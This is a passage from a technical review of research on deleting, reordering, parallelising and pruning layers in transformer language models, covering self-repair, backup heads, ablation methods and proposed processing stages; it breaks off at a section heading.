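Skipping more of the middle layers lowered performance gradually. Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters declined in much the same way when they lost the same percentage of their layers.

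Replacing every middle layer with a copy of the center layer hurt performance far more than any other change tested. The network kept its full depth, but its scores soon dropped to the level of guessing.

Running the middle layers in reverse order did less harm than skipping them, and running them in random order did less still. Sun and colleagues suggest that random order does less harm than reversal because a full reversal is as far as possible from the training order. As measured by Kendall's tau, a reversal puts every pair of layers in the wrong order, while a random order leaves half the pairs in the right order on average.

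In the parallel version, all the middle layers received the same input, and the network passed on the average of their results. This did better than skipping the layers but worse than reversing their order. Sun and colleagues then fed the average back into the same layers, so that they ran three times. This looped version did the least harm of all the treatments in both Llama and BERT.

The proposed explanation is that some layers contribute only when they receive suitable input, much as a painter who specialises in wheels needs to see the body of a car first. On a second pass, each layer can respond to what the others produced on the first, which roughly restores the serial dependence between layers.

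A duller explanation fits too. If M layers all receive the stream h, the average of their results is

h + (f₁(h) + … + f_M(h)) / M

so averaging divides every update by M. With twelve layers in parallel, a single pass adds only a twelfth of what they would add together, and three passes add roughly a quarter. Repeated passes would then help simply by bringing the total closer to its normal size. This account predicts that the best number of passes should grow in proportion to M, and that is roughly what Sun and colleagues found when they tried between 1 and 28 passes. Their own explanation may hold as well, but a comparison in which the network adds up the updates without dividing them would be a cleaner test of whether the layers need each other.

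### A common code for different functions

Networks did better with their middle layers reversed or shuffled than with those layers removed. The middle layers must therefore be able to read, and usefully add to, a stream that other layers have written in an unfamiliar order. This rules out the simple idea that each layer encodes its output in a form that only the next layer can read. If that were true, a layer out of place would receive unusable input and produce unusable output, and skipping it would be safer than running it.

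Sun and colleagues also measured how similar the residual stream is at different depths. In Llama 2 13B, the states at the middle layers formed one large group of similar states, separate from those at the first few layers and the last one or two. This is weaker evidence than the rearrangements because the stream is a running sum, so states a few layers apart share most of their terms and will look alike whether or not later layers can use their contents.

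The middle layers in these models do not all compute the same function. If they did, filling the middle with copies of one layer would reproduce the original network, but the network fails with this change. This rules out strict redundancy, in the sense of duplicate layers, at least for the middle taken as a whole. Two layers with different functions may still overlap in what they contribute.

Repeating a layer in place of its neighbours does more harm than removing them. Both treatments lose the same layers, so the extra harm must come from the surplus copies. Sun and colleagues found that skipping layers preserved the usual pattern of similarity between states, while repetition made the states drift apart. This may be because the copies make similar updates, which add up to a larger change than varied ones. Sixteen updates of equal size at right angles to one another add up to a vector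 four times as long as one update, while sixteen in the same direction add up to one sixteen times as long. The copies' updates therefore needn't be identical to move the stream well outside the range that the final layers learned to handle.

Repeating layers does much less harm when the repeats don't replace other layers. Lad and colleagues ran five consecutive layers twice each and kept the rest of the network, and some models improved on benchmarks when the repeated layers were late in the network. However, when Sun and colleagues repeated layers of Llama 2 7B two or three times to give it extra computation, it performed worse than the intact model.

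The results varied across models. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B, which it resembles in design. Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes of order. Yet it was barely affected when Belrose and colleagues deleted any single layer but the first, so a model that tolerates losing one layer won't necessarily tolerate wholesale reordering.

### Word problems and arithmetic

Under most treatments, scores fell most steeply on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, and ARC, a set of science exam questions, and less steeply on common-sense tests such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande. When the middle layers of Llama 2 7B ran in parallel, scores declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K. Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning tasks depend more on the order of layers than do tasks that rely mainly on meaning, which would be consistent with some step-by-step computation inside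 a single forward pass.

One example is a question about the total cost of three sets of clothes. The intact model multiplied $16.50, $22.50 and $42 by three, got $49.50, $67.50 and $126, and added them correctly to get $243. When a few middle layers ran in parallel, the model set up the same three multiplications but got $50.50, $70.50 and $142. It then gave the total as $192.50, although those three numbers add up to $263.

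The plan of the solution remained intact, but the arithmetic was wrong. The plan is written out in the text, where later passes can read it, whereas the layers must compute a product such as 42 × 3 within a pass or two. If multiplication needs several dependent steps, layers that all receive the same input can't carry them out in sequence.

But GSM8K also requires the model to write a long answer in which almost every number must be right, while the other benchmarks ask it to choose between options or predict a word. A small rise in the error rate per token will therefore hurt GSM8K most, even if the errors have nothing to do with serial reasoning. ARC's questions are multiple-choice and its scores also fell steeply, which is some evidence that answer length isn't the whole explanation. But the model has a narrower margin for error on a harder test, so ARC's scores could have fallen steeply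 for that reason. The results make it plausible that arithmetic relies on serial computation, but they don't isolate its effect.

### Pruning and what it costs

Engineers delete layers so that a model takes less compute to run. They call this pruning, and unlike the experiments above, it often includes some retraining. Two 2024 studies, *ShortGPT* by Men and colleagues and *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* by Gromov and colleagues, are the usual references for the claim that language models contain many removable layers. Lad and colleagues cite both as evidence that several layers perform overlapping computations.

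Retraining a model after removing layers can reduce the loss in performance or make it worse. Sun and colleagues skipped different numbers of layers in Llama 2 7B, then trained the remaining layers on science questions from ARC. The training improved performance when less than 30 percent of the layers were missing, but lowered it further above that level.

Another pruning study from 2024, *Shortened LLaMA* by Kim and colleagues, found losses that a general score can miss. According to Sun and colleagues, Kim's group removed whole layers at once and retrained the models with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of all the weights. The pruned models were still worse at answering factual questions and writing long responses. Sun and colleagues conclude that much of what the removed layers held was redundant but that some tasks needed part of it. The serial picture predicts this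 selective damage, but it would also occur if the removed layers stored facts that no other layer had.

The same study found that, in models with more than 5 billion parameters, removing attention and MLP modules separately gave better accuracy on tasks than removing whole layers, but worse perplexity. A claim that a model tolerates pruning is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure of damage and the model's size.

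### Running neighbouring layers in pairs

If neighbouring layers hardly depend on each other, a computer can run them at the same time. Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, used this to speed up existing models. They first tested different changes to every possible stretch of consecutive layers in Llama 2 7B. The intact model had a perplexity of 6.2 on their sample of text.

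Shuffling layers 15 to 25 raised perplexity to 9.1. Running layers 17 to 27 side by side, all on the same input, raised it to 9.3. This experiment added up the layers' updates, whereas Sun and colleagues averaged them in their experiments on Llama. Running layers side by side did about as little harm as shuffling them, which gives some support to the view that averaging caused part of the damage in the earlier results. The comparison is loose because the two research groups altered different layers and used different measures.

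Removing layers hurt performance more. Calvo González and colleagues could delete only a few consecutive layers before perplexity rose markedly. Merging consecutive layers into one by averaging their weights gave nearly the same results as deleting them. They suspect merging fails because the layers started training from different random weights, so averaging mixes unrelated neurons. If so, the failure is weak evidence about whether the layers compute similar functions.

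The most successful treatment paired each layer with its neighbour. Two layers, with attention A₁ and A₂ and MLPs F₁ and F₂, both receive the same x, and the output is

x + A₁(x) + F₁(x + A₁(x)) + A₂(x) + F₂(x + A₂(x))

When two layers run side by side, the second receives nothing from the first, but the next pair receives the output of both. Calvo González and colleagues paired all the layers from 4 to 29, which cut the number of successive steps from 32 to 19 and gave a perplexity of 9.1. Groups of three worked less well.

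Perplexity rises by nearly half, from 6.2 to 9.1, although they call this degradation minor. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) falls from about 16 percent to 11 percent.

Running layers in pairs leaves most of the network's serial structure intact. Among 26 layers there are 325 pairs in which the later layer could use the earlier one's result, and running the layers two at a time removes only 13 of those connections. Running 11 layers side by side removes all 55 connections among them, and it did slightly more harm than pairing 26 layers. The pairing result therefore shows that most layers can do without the latest update, but not that they can do without earlier ones.

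Calvo González and colleagues argue that the shuffling results contradict the classical belief in deep hierarchies of features, and interpret the shuffled layers as working at the same level of abstraction. That may be right for a stretch of about ten layers. But 19 successive steps are enough for a hierarchy. For example, a model that finds Texas in one pair of layers and looks up Austin in a later pair could still answer the Dallas question.

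Running layers in pairs does not automatically generate text faster. A single layer of a large model can already keep a graphics processor fully busy, so two layers on one processor would run one after the other. Calvo González and colleagues therefore split each pair across two processors. They also added the two attention updates together before either MLP ran, so that the pair works like one layer of twice the width. This restores the first layer's attention update to the second MLP's input, but not the first MLP's update.

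In tests on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, the method generated about 1.2 times as many tokens per second on average and kept 95 to 99 percent of the original accuracy without retraining. Fine-tuning the altered models recovered some of the lost accuracy. With suitable settings, the paired version of Llama 2 7B was both faster and better at prediction than the unmodified Llama 3.2 3B, which has less than half as many parameters.

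The table lists the main treatments and their effects.

| Work | Network | Treatment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veit and colleagues | 15-layer VGG | Delete any one layer | Accuracy falls to chance |
| Veit and colleagues | 54-block residual network | Delete one block | No noticeable change, except at downsampling blocks |
| Veit and colleagues | 54-block residual network | Delete 10 blocks | Error of about 20 percent |
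| Veit and colleagues | 54-block residual network | Swap random pairs of blocks | Error rises smoothly with disorder |
| Belrose and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | Delete one layer | Only the first layer is crucial |
| Lad and colleagues | GPT-2 and Pythia models | Delete one layer or swap two neighbours | 72 to 95 percent of top-choice accuracy remains; swaps do less harm; the first layer is critical |
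| Sun and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Replace the middle with copies of the center layer | Worst result, soon down to guessing |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Skip the middle layers | Gradual decline |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Run the middle in parallel and average | Better than skipping, but GSM8K suffers badly |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Reverse or shuffle the middle | Better than one parallel pass; random order beats reversal |
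| Sun and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Run the parallel middle three times | Least harm overall |
| Calvo González and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Shuffle layers 15 to 25 | Perplexity rises from 6.2 to 9.1 |
| Calvo González and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Run layers 17 to 27 side by side | Perplexity rises from 6.2 to 9.3 |
| Calvo González and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Run layers 4 to 29 in pairs | Perplexity rises from 6.2 to 9.1 |

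## Does surviving the loss of a layer show that layers are redundant?

If a network loses a layer and still gives the right answer, the layer may be redundant, with another layer supplying the same contribution. The network could also survive because the lost update was small, because nearby layers were refining the same estimate, because later layers changed their output after the loss, or because the test was too lenient to detect the damage. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and all of them are compatible with layers doing different work in sequence.

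### Small updates

In the middle of a network, swapping two neighbouring layers does less harm than deleting one. A short calculation, which is original and doesn't come from any of the works cited, shows why this can happen even if the layers do unrelated work. Let x be the residual stream entering two neighbouring blocks, let f and g be the updates that each would compute from x, and let J_f and J_g be the blocks' matrices of derivatives at x. If f is small, adding it to the second block's input changes that block's output by about J_g f. To this order of approximation, the results are

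normal order: x + f + g + J_g f

first block deleted: x + g

blocks swapped: x + g + f + J_f g

Deletion removes f + J_g f, which is mostly the update f. A swap keeps both f and g and changes the result only by J_f g − J_g f. Both terms are second order because each is a small matrix applied to a small vector.

Suppose the stream has length 1, each update has length 0.1, and each matrix shrinks any vector to at most a tenth of its length. Deletion then moves the stream by about 0.1, and a swap moves it by at most 0.02. This holds even if one block is the network's only source of "Texas" and the other is its only source of the fact that the text is in English. Swapping them would barely change the stream, but deleting either would remove information that no other block supplies.

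Running the two blocks in parallel drops only J_g f, which is at most 0.01, but these terms can add up over many blocks. Eleven blocks in parallel lose 55 of them, which total up to 0.55 if they all point the same way and up to about 0.07 if they are at right angles to each other. A small change in the stream can also have a large effect if a later layer is very sensitive to it.

The calculation assumes small derivatives, which isn't always realistic. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates of neighbouring layers in seven families of open models. In five of them (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), a layer's update tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Phi did not show this pattern. The paper also calculated the later layer's derivatives in cases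 where this cancellation occurred in Llama 3.1 8B. Along many of the main directions in the earlier update, the later layer removed almost exactly what the earlier one had added.

In those directions J_g f is about −f, so it is no longer second order. Deleting the first block then changes little, because the second block would have erased f. Swapping the blocks could do more harm than deleting one, because f stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. The evidence that swaps are milder came mainly from GPT-2, which lacks this cancellation, and from Pythia, which Patrawala and colleagues didn't test.

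### Refining one estimate

Greff and colleagues proposed their refinement account partly to explain why image networks tolerate having layers deleted or shuffled. They use "stage" for a group of blocks that refine the same features, and new features arise only between stages. If a later block in a stage is missing, the next block receives a rougher estimate of those features, but in a form it can use.

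The order of stages in a residual network can matter, with shapes found before objects, even if the blocks within each stage are almost interchangeable. If removing a block within a stage does little harm, that is evidence against the idea that every block creates a new level of representation, but not against the weaker idea that the network has a hierarchy.

Greff and colleagues tested the account on 5,000 photographs, using a 50-layer network with four stages. In the first three stages, the estimates were close to correct on average at every block, and their spread around the final value shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, the estimates tended to be too low. The shrinking spread is weak evidence for the account if the stage's output is used in place of the unknown final value, because a running sum usually gets closer to its total as it nears the last term.

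Jastrzębski and colleagues found signs of both kinds of work within single networks. They trained four image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and compared the size of each block's update with that of its input. In two of the networks, the first few blocks made large updates, up to twice as long as the input, and deleting them was catastrophic. Later blocks made much smaller updates that pointed more directly against the gradient of the loss, and deleting most of them had little effect. In the other two networks, extra layers between stages also change the representation, and no single deletion damaged these networks as severely.

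Refining blocks overlap somewhat, since a later block may make part of the correction that a deleted block would have made. But a refining block can still contribute something of its own. Jastrzębski and colleagues studied borderline images, for which a change of less than 10 percent in probability would make the classification right or wrong. Over the last five blocks of a 110-layer network, overall accuracy hardly changed, yet a substantial share of these images became correctly classified from one block to the next. Overall accuracy alone could therefore make these blocks look redundant.

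### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Self-repair occurs when later components compensate for a deleted one by changing their output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found it in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. They attributed most of the model's performance on this task to 26 heads, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output.

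Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check for duplicates. The margin between the scores for Mary and John fell by only 5 percent because other heads had taken over the copying. The team labelled the eight with the most influence "backup name movers". Four of these closely resembled the original name movers even before the removal, while others behaved differently, including one that tracked the subject of the sentence.

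McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behavior after removing the attention or MLP output of an entire layer. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They removed each output by resample ablation, which replaces it with the same component's output on another prompt. They then measured the direct effect of every other layer, meaning what its update adds to the score of the model's top answer, excluding any influence through later layers.

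On one prompt, removing attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to add more to the answer's score. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. They also found that late MLPs normally lower the leading answer's score, but lower it less when the attention layer promoting that answer is removed. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The size of the lost contribution predicted the compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92 percent of the variation.

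The network may recover the score without recovering all the information the deleted layer provided. That layer may also have supplied features for later layers to use, and McGrath and colleagues couldn't tell whether the responding layers replaced those too. In the Dallas question, for example, a network could recover some of the score for Austin without recovering its representation of Texas.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied ordinary text instead of narrow tasks and single heads instead of whole layers. They defined self-repair as the expected drop in the correct token's score when a head is removed, minus the actual drop. If a head adds 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They tested several model families, using a million tokens of text for Pythia 1B, and found self-repair for many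 heads in the later layers. It was usually partial, but it varied so much between tokens that removing the same head could lower the score by the head's full contribution on one token and improve the prediction on another.

### Spare copies, responses and released suppression

"Self-repair" covers several different events. Suppose head A adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and consider what another head, B, might do.

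| Type of compensation | B with A present | B after A's removal | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-active copy | +3 | +3 | 3 |
| Response to the loss | 0 | +2 | 1 |
| Released suppression | −2 | 0 | 1 |

If B is an always-active copy, its output doesn't change when A is removed, and the network survives if B's 3 points are enough to keep the right answer ahead. In the other two cases, B's output rises by 2 points, and the score falls by the same amount in both. But when suppression is released, nothing replaces A's contribution. A was worth only 1 point overall from the start, because B was subtracting 2 of its 3 points. At layer 23 of the Chinchilla model, almost all the compensation came from MLPs that stopped subtracting, so that compensation isn't evidence of a spare attention layer.

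In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small together contributed 0.57 to the margin for the right name in the intact model, and 1.68 after the name movers were removed. The backups were therefore already contributing before the removal, and contributed more in response to it. The total margin fell from 2.57 to 2.29, about 11 percent, a larger drop than Wang and colleagues had found.

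To isolate the response, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57, which matches the backups' original contribution only by coincidence. Without the backups' response, losing the name movers would therefore have lowered the margin by about 0.85 instead of 0.28. By contrast, holding the output of an always-active copy fixed would have changed nothing.

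Training never removes a head in this way, so the response of later heads needs an explanation. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues found the same behavior in a model trained without it, so dropout can't be the general explanation. Training does affect how strongly later heads respond. According to *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), self-repair for one of the name movers grew steadily during further training on the same task before changing abruptly.

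Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first one to do it leaves a signal in the residual stream that the job is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head does the job. In support, they found that backup heads began to copy names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This would be real redundancy, produced by the same kind of error correction as in the refinement picture. But they also list evidence against it as a general rule. For example, induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a token, don't seem to have backups.

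Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the response doesn't begin with the damage. They asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for the answer. They adjusted this signal in steps, from its normal strength through zero to the signal for the opposite answer, instead of deleting the neurons. At each step, they measured the contributions of 81 later components, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth.

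Of the 81 components, 68 responded roughly linearly to the signal, and 52 of these opposed it. If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at two strengths in between, explaining 65 to 91 percent of the variation, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the opposition is present in every normal run and that deletion merely releases it. Of the ten heads in GPT-2 small that their intervention could reach on the Mary-and-John task, seven also responded roughly linearly, and all seven opposed the signal.

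The main results concern one task and a hand-picked set of components, so they don't show that all self-repair works this way, but they fit other findings. Gong and colleagues saw the backups' response grow gradually as they removed more name movers. When Patrawala and colleagues strengthened one layer's update in an undamaged network, the next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion.

Some of the apparent self-repair comes from rescaling. Before the output layer, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If a deletion shortens the stream, rescaling enlarges what remains, including the other components' support for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate of around 30 percent for this effect, but they describe it sometimes as a share of the deleted head's direct effect and sometimes as a share of the self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues put rescaling's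 share at no more than 4.5 percent in the cases they checked, but they reversed a signal instead of removing it, which needn't shorten the stream. Gong and colleagues held the scaling fixed and found that the backup heads kept about 80 percent of their growth in importance, so rescaling doesn't explain most of that growth.

### What averages and top choices hide

An average can hide damage to the few inputs that need a particular layer, such as two-step questions. Checking only whether the top answer stays the same can also miss damage. In the original tests on GPT-2 small, the right name led by an average margin of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 over the other name. If a deletion halved that margin, the odds would fall to about 6 to 1, but the right name would still win, so the check would show no damage. A second deletion that reduced the margin by the same amount would leave the two names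 tied.

Self-repair adds to the problem because it varies from token to token. Losing a head may do little harm on average because the head is essential for some predictions and harmful for others, and these effects partly cancel. To find out whether a layer takes part in multi-step answers, researchers need to test it on questions that require several steps, and to measure the change in the answer's score or probability as well as the final choice.

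### When either of two layers is enough

Suppose that layers A and B both write "Texas" into the residual stream, and that a later layer can produce "Austin" as long as at least one copy is present. Deleting either A or B alone doesn't change the answer, because the other still supplies "Texas", but deleting both destroys it. Testing one layer at a time would therefore suggest that neither contributes anything.

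The table compares this case with three others. A damage of 1 means the whole answer is lost. The last column gives the damage from deleting both layers minus the sum of the damage from deleting each alone.

| Role of A and B | Delete A | Delete B | Delete both | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
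| Neither matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Single deletions can't distinguish the first row from the last. That requires joint ablation, which removes both layers at once. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, derivatives and single-deletion effects in the intact model, so no score based on those measurements can distinguish them.

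Wang and colleagues use a similar example in which A and B are complete serial circuits rather than single layers. One circuit might find Texas in layer 5 and Austin in layer 12, while the other finds Texas in layer 8 and Austin in layer 15. The network would survive the loss of any one of these layers, yet each circuit would still have to find the state before the capital. Redundancy and serial dependence can therefore coexist, and evidence for one isn't evidence against the other.

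Real networks show this kind of gap between single and joint deletions. In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers together with their backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Wang and colleagues could remove any one MLP after the first without much harm to performance on the task, but the model failed completely when they removed all 11. The MLP result is harder to interpret, because removing 11 disturbs the network far more than removing one, and later layers may fail just because their input is so unusual.

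A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers and about 4.3 billion possible sets, too many for a full search to be practical. Gong and colleagues narrow the search by starting with a set of components already known to matter. They measure the effect of removing every other component, both with the known set in place and without it, and look for components whose removal has a larger effect when the known set is missing.

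Among the 141 remaining heads in GPT-2 small, joint ablation ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score based on the intact model. The figure fell to 40 percent, slightly worse than chance, when the test was repeated with 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar harm to the task, which suggests that the method wasn't merely responding to general damage. Joint ablation can therefore identify backups for a particular component, but someone has to suspect that component first.

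### What takes the place of the missing update

The effect of a deletion also depends on what replaces the missing output. Suppose one number in a head's output is 11 when the relevant state is Texas and 9 when it is California. The average, 10, gives no information about the state, which is indicated by whether the number is 1 above or 1 below that average.

Mean ablation sets the number to 10, which removes the signal and keeps the constant part. Resample ablation takes the number from another prompt, so it gives either 11 or 9, which may leave the signal unchanged or replace it with the signal for the wrong state. Zero ablation sets the number to 0, which is ten times as far from the average as the normal California value, and in the same direction. A later layer could then receive an extremely strong signal for California, which would be wrong for a prompt about Texas and correct but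 exaggerated for a prompt about California.

This is what Ahmad and colleagues mean by calling every ablation a dose. The experimenter chooses the replacement, but the size and direction of the resulting change depend on the data and vary by prompt. Mean ablation isn't necessarily neutral either, because the average over a large set of prompts may not be the midpoint for a particular pair.

Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, so they replaced activations with averages over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. These averages kept the grammar but removed the information about which name appeared twice. Averaging over different sentences would have kept different information, so the precision of a mean ablation depends on the prompts chosen.

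Zero ablation also affects rescaling more than resample or mean ablation does. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia 160M on the tokens where it contributed most. Resample ablation shortened the residual stream vector on 91 percent of these tokens, mean ablation on 99 percent and zero ablation on 100 percent. Zero-ablating another head in the same model sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head had been supporting that token. Zero ablation can therefore hide a component's importance as well as exaggerate it.

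### What deletion alone can establish

If deleting a layer leaves an answer unchanged, the rest of the network can produce that answer on that input without the layer's update. This doesn't show that the layer was idle in the intact network, that another layer holds the same information, or that the remaining layers work independently. To show that two layers are redundant, researchers also need to show that deleting both does more damage than the single deletions predict, and that when one is deleted, the other supplies the missing contribution instead of merely ceasing to oppose it.

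If the answer is lost, it depended on something in the deleted update. That could be an intermediate result such as Texas, a constant that every prompt shares, or the update's effect on the size of the stream. A missing constant is less likely if the damage persists under mean ablation, but that result still doesn't show which information mattered or which later layer used it. An interchange intervention can test both by replacing Texas with California and leaving the rest of the computation running.

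## Do language models pass through recognisable stages from input to output?

Most language models tolerate the loss of any one layer between the first and last, but deleting the first is catastrophic and disturbing the last can be. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) builds on this unevenness to hypothesise that models of different families and sizes work through four stages. Under this hypothesis, the earliest layers combine tokens into words (detokenization), and the next group works out what the words mean in context (feature engineering). Later layers turn these meanings into candidates for the next token (prediction ensembling), and the last few remove the weaker candidates (residual sharpening). The abstract of a June 2025 revision called this a framework, but the published version called it a hypothesis.

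Another reason to look for stages came from centered kernel alignment, which measures how closely the pattern of similarities among inputs in one layer matches the pattern in another. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, the layers fell into blocks, with high alignment within each block and lower alignment across its edges. Neighbouring layers are alike anyway because each adds its update to a running sum, but that alone would make alignment fade gradually rather than drop sharply at the edge of a block. The drop may mean that the kind of work changes there, or only that one layer makes an unusually large update.

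### Assembling words from tokens

An uncommon word like "refurbishments" can enter the network as several tokens, each with its own vector. Detokenization would combine these vectors into a representation of the whole word, or combine a first and last name into a representation of one person. Only attention can combine information from different positions, because an MLP works on one position at a time.

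Lad and colleagues therefore measured how much attention weight falls on the preceding 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens. Heads in early layers concentrate on nearby tokens, and this preference weakens with depth. They also looked for subjoiner heads, which help build multi-token words, by comparing 16-token sequences that end in a four-token word with sequences that don't. In Pythia 2.8B, head 5 of layer 2 moved information from the word's earlier tokens to its last token, with the most weight on the first. This pattern was missing in the comparison sequences.

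Local attention alone is weak evidence because it has other uses. An induction head, for example, relies on an earlier head that looks one token back, whether or not the two tokens belong to the same word. Interventions give firmer evidence. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) applied activation patching (interchange interventions) to Llama 2 7B and traced the assembly of English words to layer 1. Attention there carries a signal from the earlier pieces of a word to the last one, using relays where necessary, and the MLP combines the signal with the last piece's own embedding. A probe on early activations could also detect whether the assembly had succeeded, scoring 0.94 to 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

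This computation is serial, since the MLP uses the output of the attention step just before it. It happens within a single layer, so swapping whole layers could not reveal it. It is also more concentrated than the stage that Lad and colleagues describe. Earlier work had placed the process mostly in early to middle layers, and *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes it as unfolding across layers. The single-layer result concerns one model and one language, so both descriptions may be right for the cases they cover.

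Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding and write that it depends only on the current token. That can't be true of the whole layer, because attention in the first layer reads other positions. It is true of the first MLP in Pythia, where attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input. In GPT-2 and Llama, the MLP runs after attention, so its input includes some context.

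Lad and colleagues list catastrophic damage from deleting or swapping layers as a sign of detokenization, but among the early layers only the first causes such damage in every model. If that layer's special function is to convert the embedding into a form that the other layers can use, the damage is poor evidence about the assembly of tokens into words. That assembly may continue in later layers that can be deleted without catastrophic damage.

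### Features before predictions

The word "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Lad and colleagues looked for where such differences become readable by training a linear probe at every layer on Word-in-Context, a standard test. The probe uses the residual stream at a word that occurs in two sentences to predict whether the word has the same meaning in both. Its accuracy rises through the early layers, peaks around the middle and then declines.

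The rise and peak are consistent with a stage that builds features. The decline is harder to interpret, because a linear probe finds only information that a weighted sum can extract. Later layers may discard the word's meaning once they have used it, or re-encode it in a form the probe can't detect. Lad and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which probes for sentiment, truth and time showed a similar pattern, and model-editing work that located factual knowledge in the MLPs of middle layers.

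Lad and colleagues then applied the logit lens to see whether these features had begun to shape the prediction. The provisional predictions had high entropy through the early and middle layers, meaning they were spread widely over the vocabulary, even at depths where the probe already worked well. Lad and colleagues conclude that the features exist at those depths before the network uses them to predict.

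The text adds that the KL divergence from the final prediction is low in these layers, which is almost certainly a slip for "high". A vague provisional prediction can't be close to a much sharper final one. If the provisional prediction is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens and the final one evenly over 20 of them, the divergence is log₂(50,000/20), or about 11.3 bits. The text also describes the divergence falling steadily from about the middle layers onwards, so it must be high before that.

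Even with this correction, the logit lens may understate what the early layers have computed, because its prediction can be vague when they hold the right information in a different form. The claim that features come first and predictions later therefore needs support from a method without this weakness.

### Neurons that promote and suppress tokens

Around the middle of the network, the entropy and KL curves begin to fall. Lad and colleagues attribute the change partly to prediction neurons, which they identify from the model's weights. Each neuron in an MLP writes a fixed vector w_out into the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Multiplying this vector by the output matrix W_U gives

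W_U · w_out

which is the neuron's direct effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary. The procedure picks out neurons whose effects have high kurtosis, meaning that a few tokens receive far larger effects than the rest. If the distribution is skewed towards positive values, the neuron strongly raises a few tokens and counts as a prediction neuron. If the skew is negative, it strongly lowers a few tokens and counts as a suppression neuron.

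Across the 16 models, prediction neurons begin to appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85 percent of the depth, or around layer 27 in a 32-layer model. The KL divergence falls fastest where their share rises. In the strongest Phi models, nearly 15 percent of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25 percent are suppression neurons, several times the density in GPT-2 or Pythia. Phi-1 has fewer prediction neurons than its successors, and its KL divergence falls less steeply.

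The neuron and curve measurements are not fully independent, because both use the same output matrix. Suppose a neuron in layer 5 writes a feature that a later layer converts into a higher score for "Austin". The neuron contributes to the prediction, but neither the test on W_U · w_out nor the logit lens at layer 5 will detect it. Both methods detect a contribution only once it is in the output layer's format. Some of the apparent change at mid-depth could therefore be a change of format.

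To test whether the neurons work together, Lad and colleagues used neuron activity in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the token after a 24-token passage would end in "-ing". They chose 32 prediction and suppression neurons with highly variable activity and trained probes on each neuron alone, then on growing groups of the best ones. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, some of which matched the model's accuracy. Groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron or the model.

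If the neurons were exact copies, combining them would not improve accuracy. Three independent voters that are each right 70 percent of the time reach 78 percent by majority vote, while three identical voters stay at 70. The gain from grouping therefore shows that the neurons carry partly different information, so they overlap without being strictly redundant. It doesn't show that the network combines them the way the probe does. The probe outperforms the model, but it has an easier task, because it only answers a yes-or-no question while the model has to choose one token from its entire vocabulary.

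The stages in this hypothesis follow one another in depth, but the third contains an ensemble, in which many neurons spread over many layers make overlapping contributions to the prediction of the next token. Lad and colleagues suggest that the residual stream allows shallow sub-networks to form during training and operate in parallel, much as Veit and colleagues had argued for image classifiers, and that this explains why the middle of the network tolerates deletions. But the tolerant region also includes much of the feature-engineering stage, so robustness alone can't show where the ensemble begins.

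### The last few layers

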